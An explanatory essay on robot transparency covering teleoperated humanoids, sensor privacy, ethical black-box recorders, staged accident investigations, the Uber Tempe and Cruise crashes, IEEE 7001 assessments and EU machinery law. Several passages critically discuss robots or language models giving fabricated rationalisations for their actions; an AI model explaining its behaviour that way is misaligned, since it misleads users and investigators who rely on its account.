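Walsh once made the same mistake. When a friend asked how a self-service checkout recognised fruit and vegetables, he guessed that an algorithm sorted them by colour and shape. The friend pointed to a display behind him that showed a human operator doing it. Walsh uses this story to support his law, but the law would stop autonomous systems from passing for something else, and in this case a person was passing for an autonomous system.

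Humanoid makers have differed in how openly they disclose remote human control. At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, people remotely assisted the Optimus humanoids that served drinks and chatted with guests. The stage presentation did not explain this, although one robot told a guest who asked that a human was assisting it. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it told buyers that its staff could guide the robot through chores it had not learned, with the owner's approval. But a visitor to the house has not given approval and may not know that a stranger can see them. More people may soon be in that position. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and cites a projection of about 82,000 for 2026.

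Remote control also changes the answer to "Why did you do that?" The robot's control software may only be following a joystick, in which case the goal that explains the movement is the operator's. If the robot stops, its log can show that the operator released the joystick but not why. Many robots also share control with their operators, so a true answer has to identify whether the robot or the operator caused the stop.

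| What happened in the doorway | A true short answer | Who can explain further |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping rule applied, with no operator connected | "Someone is within half a metre of me." | The robot |
| The operator released the joystick | "My operator stopped me." | The operator |
| The operator drove forward, but the stopping rule overrode her | "My operator was driving me forward, but I stop when someone is this close." | The robot for the stop, the operator for the attempt |
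| The connection failed | "I have lost contact with my operator." | The robot |

If the operator released the joystick, the robot should pass the question on to her. If its speech program answered "I was letting you through", it would be giving a made-up reason for her decision. Her own answer may also be wrong, because people misremember and make excuses.

Danaher proposes asking whose motives any robot's social signals serve. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man to send. The comparison is almost literal when a remote operator controls the robot. If the robot tells the woman, "I enjoy our talks," the words may come from an employee whose company wants her to renew a subscription.

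*The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) asks whether autonomous and remotely controlled drones should carry different markings, and whether disclosure should be constant. If an operator can take over a robot during a visit, a single announcement of "I am a robot" at the door is not enough. The statement would still be true after the operator took over, but the visitor could reasonably assume that nobody was watching. A light that stays on whenever an operator is connected would be better, provided people know what it means.

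### Cameras, microphones and stored data

The visitor needs to know where the robot's cameras and microphones are, whether they are on and whether anyone can watch or listen live. He should also be able to find out what the robot stores, for how long, who receives it and whom to ask about it. The draft standard's second level for bystanders covers only the sensors' positions and the stored data. Winfield and colleagues also specify that the hospital vacuum cleaner will store no personal data.

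A robot's face doesn't reliably show where its sensors are. The fictional teddy bear's eyes are cameras, but another robot might have painted eyes and a camera in its chest, so a visitor who steps out of its apparent gaze may still be on camera.

The robot could carry a short privacy notice on its body, with a code that links to the details, because a notice on the maker's website won't help someone who is in the flat for ten minutes. A recording light is more trustworthy if it shares a circuit with the camera, so that software can't switch off the light and leave the camera running. Someone who can't see the light needs a spoken notice. Walsh points out that many US states, along with Australia, Canada and Germany, already require people to be told before someone records their telephone call.

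A care robot may have good reasons to collect data. Boden and colleagues describe one that monitors a vulnerable person day and night and sends the information to a hospital. They say the benefit has to be weighed against her privacy and the data should be kept only for a limited time. The visitor gets no medical benefit from being recorded, so the case for storing his image is weaker.

Explanations can reveal private information, a risk that Winfield and colleagues raise for the child who owns the teddy bear. If the visitor asks the care robot what it is doing, "I am bringing her nine o'clock tablets" is true but reveals that the woman takes medicine. The robot could instead say "I am going to the bedroom and will wait until you have passed", which tells the visitor what he needs to know.

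## Recording what a robot did, for accident investigators

The cameras and microphones that worry visitors may provide the best evidence of what happened in an accident. Asking the robot afterwards is a poor substitute, because it may be broken or its answer may be a rationalisation. Investigators need a record that the robot made at the time, and they may depend on the manufacturer to get it.

### A flight recorder for robots

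*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes equipping every robot with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and data about the robot's internal state. Winfield and Jirotka argue that investigators need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one. They call the box "ethical" because they think leaving it out would be unethical.

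Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*). A flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may keep only 30 seconds (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*).

The 2020 paper also cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines. Only about 20% happened while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance, and many happened while someone was troubleshooting. A recorder that stopped whenever someone switched the robot to manual control could therefore miss a large share of accidents.

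### What the draft standard records

The 2022 paper contains draft 0.1 of an open standard for recorders in social robots, meaning robots designed to interact with people. The standard describes a software module that runs alongside the robot's controller or on a separate computer. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use these records to answer "Why did you just do that?", but note that this would break the one-way rule. A robot could avoid the conflict by keeping a second copy of its log for answering questions.

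One record in the module identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, with contact details. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others hold data from the robot's operation. They have fields for:

- the position each motor was told to reach and the position it actually reached
- readings from touch, infrared, temperature and motion sensors
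- battery level and Wi-Fi connection
- camera images and sound clips
- commands from the user and the robot's replies, as text
- each decision, as a numerical code, with an optional reason in words.

Nearly all of these fields are optional. The draft requires only the robot's own clock time and housekeeping data in each operating record, so a recorder that stored no sensor readings could conform. The draft also has no field for the robot's position in the building, although the 2020 paper lists position among the things to record. A maker would have to add it in one of the fields the draft leaves free.

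Every record has a date and a time, to the millisecond, from the recorder's clock. The robot's clock time goes in a separate field in case the two differ. If the robot's clock is two minutes fast, an investigator can correct for the difference before comparing the log with the time of an emergency call. In the draft's sample log, one record has a time stamp about 11 seconds earlier than the record before it, presumably because someone copied the time from an earlier entry. In a real log, an investigator would have to work out whether the clock or the order was wrong.

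The suggested interval is two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and ten seconds or more for camera images. The recorder stores a user's commands whenever they occur. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers a metre between two motor records and at least five metres between two images, and a person can fall in less than two seconds. Storage space is no reason to record so rarely. An image in the draft's example is about 300 kilobytes, so a day of images taken every ten seconds comes to about 2.7 gigabytes, or twice that in the draft's text format.

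When the memory is full, each new record replaces the oldest. This works in aircraft partly because a crash usually ends the recording. A care robot may keep working for days after someone has fallen, and the draft has no command to freeze the memory, so the robot could overwrite the evidence before anyone thinks to look for it.

Each record also ends with a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. If a fault garbles the record, the code no longer matches. But the draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, so anyone who deliberately alters a record can compute a matching code. A digital signature would make tampering much harder to hide, unless the tamperer had the key. Winfield (2022) acknowledged when he published the draft that it was incomplete and covered only the data and their format. It leaves out encryption, access to the data and the strength of the box. A finished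 version could supply the open standard that logs must follow at level 3 of IEEE 7001's scale for accident investigators.

### A care robot beside a fallen resident

Suppose a neighbour finds an elderly woman on the floor of her hall at seven in the morning, with her care robot standing next to her. She remembers only getting up in the night. The robot may have knocked her over, she may have tripped over it while it stood still, or she may have fallen by herself before it arrived. The table shows what an investigator could learn as the robot's record becomes more detailed.

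| Added to the record | Entries | What she can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 02:13:20: woman walking, robot a metre away. 02:13:30: woman on the floor, robot beside her | The robot was already there when she fell | Whether it was moving when she fell |
| Sensor readings, commands and motor data | 02:13:24: scanner reads 0.44 m; commanded and measured speed both 0.3 m/s. 02:13:26: bumper pressed | The robot was driving just before contact, its scanner had detected something, and its wheels obeyed the controller | Why the controller didn't stop for something within half a metre |
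| Decisions | 02:13:18: "drive to charger" selected. No "stop" afterwards | The robot was on its way to the charger and never chose to stop | Whether it rejected the scanner reading as an error or gave something else priority |
| Reasons | "Battery at 9%" | The low-battery rule was in control and took priority over the stopping rule | Why the maker put the rules in that order |

Video alone might have led the investigator to recommend a night light, but the whole record lets her recommend moving the stopping rule to the top of the list, which would protect every other owner of the same robot.

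The log is less helpful for explaining why the robot didn't call for help. A robot records reasons only for decisions it makes, and the log contains no decision to make a call. Investigators call such an omission an "unevent", something that should have happened but didn't. To explain it, the investigator has to read the robot's specification or code to find out what the maker designed the robot to do.

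Winfield and colleagues recommend linking facts like these through why-because analysis. The investigator draws a graph of causes and tests each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. If the battery had been full, the robot would have stayed where it was, so the low battery belongs in the graph.

They test the method on a case they invented. A woman called Rose falls from a chair while reaching into a high cupboard, and her robot fails to raise the alarm. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her flat, that its camera data were faulty, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The investigators learn the rest only from interviews. A cleaner had wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors, and Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm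 bracelet. The bracelet would not have worked anyway, because its signal also went through the hub. The investigators recommend a backup connection and a message to an engineer, instead of to Rose, when the network fails.

### Staged accidents

Whoever writes an invented case decides what the investigators find, so RoboTIPS, a British research project to which Winfield and Jirotka belong, tested the process by staging accidents with real robots. Volunteers improvised the parts of the victim and witnesses. Investigators who had not seen the accident then inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the recorder's data.

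RoboTIPS (2025) briefly describes two of these investigations. In 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with Pepper, a humanoid that the team had programmed to behave in a particular way. The two investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in it. The 2023 case involved a girl whose attachment to a robot dog had become addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. The investigators used the witnesses' accounts and the data to find the cause of the dog's behaviour, though a recorder in a toy can show only what the toy did, not how distressed the child was.

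*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports the third case in more detail. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. Paul says the frame stopped responding. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

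The recorder was supposed to store 12 values once a second, but a fault that day stopped it from recording anything from the muscle sensors that control the frame. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but the investigators had low confidence in this without the muscle readings. The position data also came from the frame's elbows, so it might have missed a shove with the shoulder.

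They had high confidence about the second accident, because every value dropped to zero when Paul fell. The paper calls this "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure, and the organisers had indeed cut the power. But it also reports from the debriefing that a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. It recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working. In this case, Paul's account and the stiffness of the frame, which stopped the paramedic from moving his arm, also suggested that the frame had failed rather than the recorder.

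The investigators found the data hard to read and wanted a tool that could plot or replay them. They also wished they had looked at the log before the interviews, to ask better questions. But they saw a risk in looking at the log first, because it can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

These exercises show that investigators can combine a robot's log with testimony to reach correct conclusions. They do not measure how much the log helped, because nobody investigated the same accidents without it. The lead investigator in the exoskeleton case, Carl Macrae, had co-written the project's 2020 proposal for investigating robot accidents, so he knew the method better than most investigators would.

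### Tempe, 2018

Investigators have had better data from driverless cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. After watching video from the car, the city's police chief said the crash would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

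The car's data was evidence against that. In its 2019 final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates air crashes, reconstructed how the software had classified Herzberg as the car approached.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
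| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and identified a danger of collision, but held back its response |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

The sensors had detected her despite the darkness. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. The engineers had deliberately included the one-second delay before the alert to keep the car from reacting to false alarms.

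To find this sequence, an investigator needed the intermediate results, which are the labels and predicted paths that the software passed from one stage to the next. She could not have found it in the video or in a log of only raw sensor readings and motor commands. The draft standard for social robots has no specific field for intermediate results.

The Safety Board could not tell from the data why Uber had designed the software this way or why the operator wasn't watching the road, so it relied on interviews, company documents, a camera inside the car and phone records. It found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised operators.

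### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about six metres. Its cameras and other sensors recorded the event, and Cruise staff learned of the dragging within hours.

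Cruise met regulators the next day. According to a report that the company commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published in January 2024, its representatives played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. They expected regulators to see what had happened without an explanation, but in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators.

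California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the US road safety regulator $1.5 million because its written crash reports left out the dragging. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

A better recorder would have made no difference here. Cruise's engineers could see what the machine had done and work out why, but the company was not transparent with the regulators. Under IEEE 7001's definition, a complete log that stays with the maker does not count as transparency. Conversely, the maker of a cheap care robot with no recorder could cooperate fully with investigators and still be unable to say why the robot hit someone.

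Regulators can guard against incomplete accounts by requiring the raw data along with the company's report and having someone independent compare the two. This is harder with a home robot. Winfield and colleagues point out that after an accident like Rose's, the family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong.

### Recording reasons in a learned policy

The draft standard's sample record comes from a simple robot on wheels. It lists "obstacle detected" as the reason for a left turn. It also shows that two of the robot's eight infrared sensors had higher readings than the rest and that the wheels were turning in opposite directions, so an investigator can check the stated reason against the readings.

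A learned policy has no reason of this kind that could be logged. Its maker could fill the "reason" field by having a language model describe each movement, but these descriptions would be rationalisations, and their time stamps would make them look official. If the policy itself writes text before it moves, the recorder should store that text as one of the robot's outputs and not under "reason", because experiments have found that such text may have little effect on the movement.

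Investigators may also want to interview the robot. *On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour*, by Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, considers what it means for accident investigations that robots can now give detailed accounts of their own and people's behaviour. Investigators could give a fluent account from a robot with a face more weight than it deserves. They would do better to treat it like any other witness statement and check it against the log.

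A more useful record for a learned policy would let the investigator run the policy again. It would contain every image and joint reading the policy received, the exact version of its weights and any random numbers it used. The investigator could then erase the woman from the images and see whether the movement changed, as in the tests of whether an explanation is faithful. One image every ten seconds is far too few for this. If the policy receives ten images a second, each of 300 kilobytes, the images will take up about 11 gigabytes an hour. The maker could set the robot to keep only the last half-hour, but the robot would then have to detect the accident and save the recording at once.

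### Privacy and access to the record

A recorder that captures enough detail to replay an accident also records the woman's home life. The 2020 proposal for a robot like Pepper includes camera images, the text of what people say to it and, ideally, the raw sound from its microphones. In a small flat, that would include her conversations with her doctor, her walks to the bathroom at night and any visitors.

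Some accidents can be explained without the most intrusive data. In the invented case of the woman in the hall, the scanner readings, motor data and robot's decisions revealed the cause, and the video added little. A recorder could store these three for a day and keep images for only a few minutes unless the bumper or an accelerometer registered a blow. Sound could be limited to commands addressed to the robot. However, such a recorder could delete useful evidence in cases like the robot dog's, where the harm builds up over weeks and no blow triggers it to save the images. Even a log without pictures could intrude on the woman's privacy, since scanner readings could reveal when she gets up at night.

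Who may read the record matters as much as what it contains. Winfield and colleagues list debugging and product improvement among the benefits of a recorder, but a maker that can read the record whenever it likes is in effect watching the woman at home. Her insurer might want the record to dispute a claim, and her children might want it to check on her. One solution is to encrypt the record so that opening it takes two keys, one held by her or her representative and the other by an independent investigator. A court could authorise access if she had died or refused to cooperate.

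Aviation limits how people may use the evidence as well as who may see it. Winfield and colleagues explain that information from a major air accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. People are more likely to speak openly under this rule. But an injured woman may need the log to win compensation, and IEEE 7001 lists lawyers among the people who need to understand an accident. A rule for robots could protect witness statements in this way while still giving her the robot's data.

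Such a rule also needs an investigator to apply it. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, found that no agency was responsible for investigating robot accidents in private homes. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive investigates accidents at work, so its remit would arguably cover a robot in a care home but not the same model in someone's flat. The 2020 paper proposes teams with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened, and one of the maker's senior engineers. The manager and the engineer know things the others need, but both may have an interest in the outcome, so neither should have sole control of the log.

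Until such teams exist, the woman's family can only contact the manufacturer. Under the draft standard, the recorder stores the responsible person's telephone number, but the family can't read it there, so the robot also needs the number on an outside label.

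## Assessing a robot against the standard, and what the law adds

A System Transparency Assessment (STA) gives a robot's IEEE 7001 levels and the evidence for them. If the maker of a care robot published one, a family could find out before an accident whether the robot keeps a usable log. A System Transparency Specification (STS) uses the same levels before or during design to set out what the finished robot must provide. Both are voluntary, and hardly anyone seems to have published one for a real robot. European Union law covers less but is binding. From January 2027, it is due to require some machines to communicate to their operators what they are about to do and why.

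### Choosing the levels

To choose the levels, a maker starts with an ethical risk assessment. The maker's team lists the ways the robot could harm people, judges how likely and how serious each one is, and looks for changes that would prevent it. BS 8611, the British guide to this process, covers more than injuries. StandICT.eu's *Robots and robotic devices* explains that most physical hazards also bring psychological ones, because people feel fear and stress. For example, a robot that always stops ten centimetres from a woman's shins may make her afraid to cross her own hall, even if it never touches her.

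Suppose the maker of the care robot identifies four hazards. For each one, the maker works out what kind of transparency would reduce the hazard and enters the matching level in the specification.

| Hazard | What would reduce it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The user assumes that the robot will call for help if she falls | An answer to "What would you do if I fell down?" | Users 4 |
| The robot films a visitor without his knowledge | Cues that show where the cameras are, and public information about stored data | Public 2 |
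| The maker tested the robot only with people who walk unaided | A description of the tests | Certifiers 2 |
| The robot knocks someone over at night and nobody can work out why | A log that includes the reasons for decisions | Accident investigators 4 |

A year later, the maker assesses the finished robot and finds that it meets levels 1 and 3 for users, and level 2 for the public, certifiers and accident investigators. Anyone who compares this assessment with the specification can see that the robot doesn't answer "what if" questions or log its reasons. The maker can add these features or publicly explain why it left them out. Without the specification, a buyer would see the low level for investigators but wouldn't know that the maker had once thought a higher one necessary.

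Checking whether a robot reaches a level is fairly easy, but choosing the levels takes judgement. Winfield, in *RoboTed*, calls ethical risk assessment subjective and says it may miss some risks. He says it succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, add that the ethical hazards of assistive robots differ between groups of people. Technology may already have marginalised many users of these robots, which can expose them to more hazards than other people. A team that has never worked with people who have dementia might not foresee that a user could forget overnight that she owns a robot and mistake it for a stranger every morning.

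### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

Winfield and colleagues use two invented products to show how both documents work. RoboTED is a robot teddy bear that talks through an online chatbot, recognises faces with the cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. nextVac, a company that makes vacuum cleaners for homes, wants to develop one for hospitals, clinics and care homes. The table gives the assessment of the bear and the specification for the vacuum cleaner.

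| Group | RoboTED: levels reached, with evidence | nextVac's cleaner: levels required, with means |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual that explains the risks to parents, and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual that follows an international standard for instructions, and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot | 1 and 2: an obviously mechanical design with lights and sounds, cues to the sensors, and public information about stored data |
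| Safety certifiers | 2: a certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the bear and how the maker validated it | 3: certificates under the relevant safety standards, similar descriptions, and a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2: a data log | 3: a data log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three |

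The bear's designers assessed its ethical risks first. They identified physical hazards, such as an overheating battery or someone tripping over the bear, and psychological ones, such as a child becoming addicted to it or believing that it cares about her. They also found weak security, poor protection for pictures and voice recordings, and no data log. Without a log, accidents would have been almost impossible to investigate, and the bear would have scored 0 for accident investigators. The designers recommended adding one, and the STA assumes that the maker did.

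The manual addresses several of the other hazards with warnings to parents about addiction, deception and over-trust, and instructions for guarding against hackers and checking that the bear's personal data is gone. A risk assessment can also lead to new functions. Winfield's example is the message "RoboTed needs to sleep now", which could end a long play session.

In the STA, the bear gets no credit for a "why did you just do that?" function, although it can hold a conversation. If a child asked why it had waved, the chatbot would probably answer. But nothing in the description of the bear connects the chatbot to the program that moves the arm, so the answer would be a rationalisation. An assessor who accepted any spoken reply as evidence would assign the bear too high a transparency level.

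The bear does worst on transparency to the public. A friend who comes to play may hear that the bear is a robot, but nobody tells her that its eyes are cameras. At level 2, the bear would have to show where its sensors are, and the maker would have to publish what the bear stores. The designers had good reason to aim for that level, since they found that the bear protected pictures poorly. The toy safety certificate is relevant to the battery but hardly to a child's attachment to the bear or a friend's privacy.

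At level 2 for lawyers, the family of an injured child can obtain the risk assessment and see which harms the maker had foreseen. This gives a cautious maker a reason to keep the assessment short, because any hazard on the list could count against it in court. But a court might also treat omitting an obvious hazard as negligence.

nextVac starts by visiting healthcare sites and talking to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification, followed by a first product specification, and only then assesses the ethical risks. It repeats these steps until the design is feasible and deals with both the risks and the need for transparency. Patients are missing from the list of people it consults, though they will meet the machine in corridors and some will be confused or unsteady on their feet. Menon and colleagues would presumably want them included.

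nextVac also explains why it doesn't require some of the higher levels, which Winfield and colleagues present as a useful part of the exercise. It leaves out "why" and "what if" functions because it doesn't expect the cleaner to need a complex interface. The machine will have only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It doesn't require a log of reasons because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

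The argument about the log is reasonable for a simple machine. Suppose the cleaner stops in a doorway and a nurse falls over it. If the program can stop the machine only for an obstacle or a flat battery, and the log shows an obstacle 20 centimetres away and a battery at 60%, the investigator can work out that the obstacle stopped it. If an update replaces the rules with a learned policy, she can no longer do this, and nextVac should revise the specification. Lights and sounds are a weaker substitute for answers to questions, because an agency nurse on her first shift may not know what a flashing amber light means.

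The specification also requires a log that follows an existing standard, although no such standard existed for robots in general in 2021. Winfield and colleagues don't explain how nextVac would meet this requirement without one.

### How much use anyone has made of the standard

There seems to be no published STA of a real robot. Makers may have assessed their robots without publishing the results, so the standard may have more users than is publicly known.

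One real case that comes close is described in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot* (McGinn, Scott and colleagues, 2023), which studied the introduction of a robot to the radiology department of a European hospital. The researchers used an "ethics canvas", a tool for thinking through a technology's effects, to identify 49 ways the robot was likely to affect the people involved and 11 ways its failure or misuse could disrupt the service. This led to eight measures to reduce harm. They then assessed the risks using BS 8611, found nine that were highly likely to occur, and proposed eight more measures.

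A maker could use results like these to choose transparency levels, but the paper's abstract mentions neither IEEE 7001 nor an assessment of transparency. Winfield co-wrote the paper, so the team almost certainly knew about the standard. The study shows that hospitals and robot makers can carry out the risk assessment in practice, but it provides no evidence about the STA or the STS.

Researchers have given the standard more attention. The University of Bath's research portal records 95 citations of the 2021 paper by Winfield and colleagues. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the STA and the STS in a review of standards. Schor, Norval and colleagues used IEEE 7001 to explore how designers understand transparency, and point out that nobody yet understands how well such standards help designers. The standard also appears in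 the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. None of these is an example of a company using the standard on a robot.

The IEEE Standards Association says IEEE 7001 complements its own certification work, which includes the CertifAIEd programme. CertifAIEd covers transparency, but its specification (IEEE, 2022) sets its own criteria, in up to three levels. A buyer therefore couldn't tell from a CertifAIEd mark which of IEEE 7001's five levels a robot had reached for each group. The association's article about IEEE 7001 doesn't name any company that has adopted the standard.

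### Criticisms and replies

Critics could fairly object that the draft sets a low bar for compliance, since a robot needs to reach only level 1 for a single group. Winfield and colleagues rely on the full assessment to prevent misunderstanding, but this works only if buyers know to ask for it. A shopper who sees "IEEE 7001 compliant" on a toy that qualifies because of its decent manual has no reason to suspect that it scored 0 for the other four groups. A hospital is in a stronger position because it can ask every bidder for all five results and the evidence behind them.

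The levels also don't measure quality, so two manuals can both reach level 1 even if users find one clear and the other muddled. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) proposes a scale for how transparent people find a robot's behaviour, which its authors believe is the first of its kind. It warns that asking "Is the robot transparent?" may not be enough, because people understand the word differently. A scale like this could show the difference between the two manuals, but it measures what people perceive, so a robot that gives fluent but false explanations could score well on it.

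A certification scheme proposed by Eide and Holt (2026) in *ARC*, and being developed by their company, Wybe Labs, comes closer to testing quality. Its draft criteria include whether a robot's stated reasoning matches its behaviour and whether supervisors without technical training can check it. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't fully worked out how to design the test scenarios or score the results. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. Even a good score for consistency would not prove that an explanation is faithful, because a robot can learn to write reasons that fit its movements. A hospital would need the STA to establish whether a robot has a "why" function, a user study to test whether people understand its answers, and experiments on the controller to test whether the answers are true.

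Designers may find that the standard sets them a target without helping them reach it. Schor and colleagues note that designers often don't know how to make a system transparent. Winfield and colleagues concede that the lack of detailed advice is a limitation, but argue that the standard's clear description of the two processes is a strength. The gap matters less at the lower levels, where other standards can fill it. For user manuals, for example, the draft recommends an international standard on preparing instructions. It matters most for "why" functions, where a designer has to choose between very different methods and can easily pick one that produces rationalisations.

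A robot can also change after its assessment. Chance and colleagues argue that most existing standards assume a fixed sequence from requirements to deployment, which is unlikely to suit systems that adapt while in use. They call for certification that continues at run time. Suppose a care robot passes the test of its "why" function in spring and then receives new weights every month. By autumn, its answers may no longer match what its controller does. A maker could date each STA, tie it to a software version and repeat the relevant tests after every update.

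Makers don't have to follow the standard. The IEEE Computer Society's *AI Is Everywhere* (2025) argues that voluntary standards and independent scrutiny are all the more necessary because companies are releasing AI systems without formal oversight. That need doesn't give a maker with poor results a reason to publish them, but pressure from customers might. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, said that companies have to follow a standard once customers or regulators demand certification. She was referring to International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, but a group of hospitals could create the same pressure by requiring an STA in their tenders.

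Greater openness can also weaken security. Winfield and colleagues accept that secrecy is often a first line of defence, and they want makers to link their transparency documents closely to standards for information security. One of the draft's examples is a program that supports medical decisions. Someone checks that the system encrypts patient information in storage and in transit, and shows it only to a fixed list of providers. A maker can reveal how it protects the data without revealing the data or the key. Separating the five groups also helps, because a maker can show its source code to a certifier in confidence.

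The conflict with privacy is harder to resolve. A care robot that keeps a detailed log may earn a higher level on the scale for accident investigators, and it loses no points on that scale for recording visitors. nextVac avoids the problem by excluding personal data from its log. A care robot can't easily do that, because investigators often need to know the movements and requests of the person it looks after. Winfield and colleagues leave such conflicts to the ethical risk assessment, so the outcome depends on whether the assessment team considers visitors' privacy.

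### What the EU's machinery law requires

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for machines on the EU market. The Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Many household appliances come under other EU laws, so the Regulation matters most for robots in places such as factories, warehouses and hospitals.

One requirement, in section 1.1.6(g), resembles the "why" function in IEEE 7001. It applies to machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour or logic and can work with varying degrees of autonomy. Where relevant, the maker must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or body movement. The maker must also design it so that operators can learn from it, in terms they understand, "what it is going to do and why".

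None of the draft's levels for users matches the EU requirement, because it is about the robot's next action and operators presumably should not have to ask. At the doorway, a care robot might say, "I am going to back into the hall because someone needs to come through." A robot could do this and still be unable to explain its previous action, so a maker that wants to satisfy both the law and level 3 may need two functions.

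The duty applies only to self-evolving machines, so it doesn't cover one that follows fixed rules, such as nextVac's cleaner. Makers and authorities could disagree about a robot with a learned policy whose weights never change after sale, since training shaped its behaviour but that behaviour no longer evolves. The Annex also applies its safety requirements only where the corresponding hazard exists.

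The duty is to operators, whom the Annex defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A nurse who pushes the robot out of the way would count, and the woman who sends it for her tablets probably would too. The visitor in the doorway is not an operator, but the Annex calls him an "exposed person" if he is in the danger zone. In some cases he is entitled to a warning sound or light before the machine starts, with enough time to leave the danger zone or stop the machine from starting. He would know from the signal that the robot was about to move, but not which way or why.

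If current technology makes a requirement impossible to meet, the law also requires the maker to design the machine to come as close as possible. The maker of a robot with a learned policy could argue that nobody can reliably extract the policy's reasons, and that announcing the current subtask is the best it can do. Announcing the subtask would be better than having a language model invent a reason. The law requires that operators be able to understand what the machine communicates but, unlike the IEEE definition, doesn't separately require the information to be honest. People find rationalisations easy to understand, so an authority that checked only for comprehension could approve them.

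The duty also appears under "Ergonomics", among principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. An authority might therefore focus more on whether a machine's announcements make it less stressful to work with than on whether the stated reason is the real one.

### A record that only the authorities can request

Under Section 1.2.1 of the Annex, it must be possible to record data about the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines. The maker must ensure that the machine or its support systems keep this data for a year after collection. The section separately requires a five-year log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale and of data about interventions.

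A year of records is much longer than a flight recorder covers, but storing it is practical if the entries are small. Safety software that writes 100 bytes ten times a second produces about 32 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card. If the safety system is itself a neural network, replaying its decisions also requires the camera images. At ten images a second and 300 kilobytes each, a year of continuous operation would produce about 95,000 gigabytes. The Annex requires data on the "decision-making process" but does not specify whether that includes images, and a maker will probably prefer to read it as excluding them because that is cheaper.

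The record may also leave out the decision that caused an accident. In the invented night-time accident, the care robot drove into a woman because its low-battery rule took priority over its stopping rule. If both rules belong to a software-based safety system, the record should show the conflict. But if the low-battery rule, which sent the robot to its charger, belongs to the ordinary navigation software, a maker could argue that the duty covers only the stopping rule. An investigator would then learn that the robot had failed to stop, but not that it was heading for its charger.

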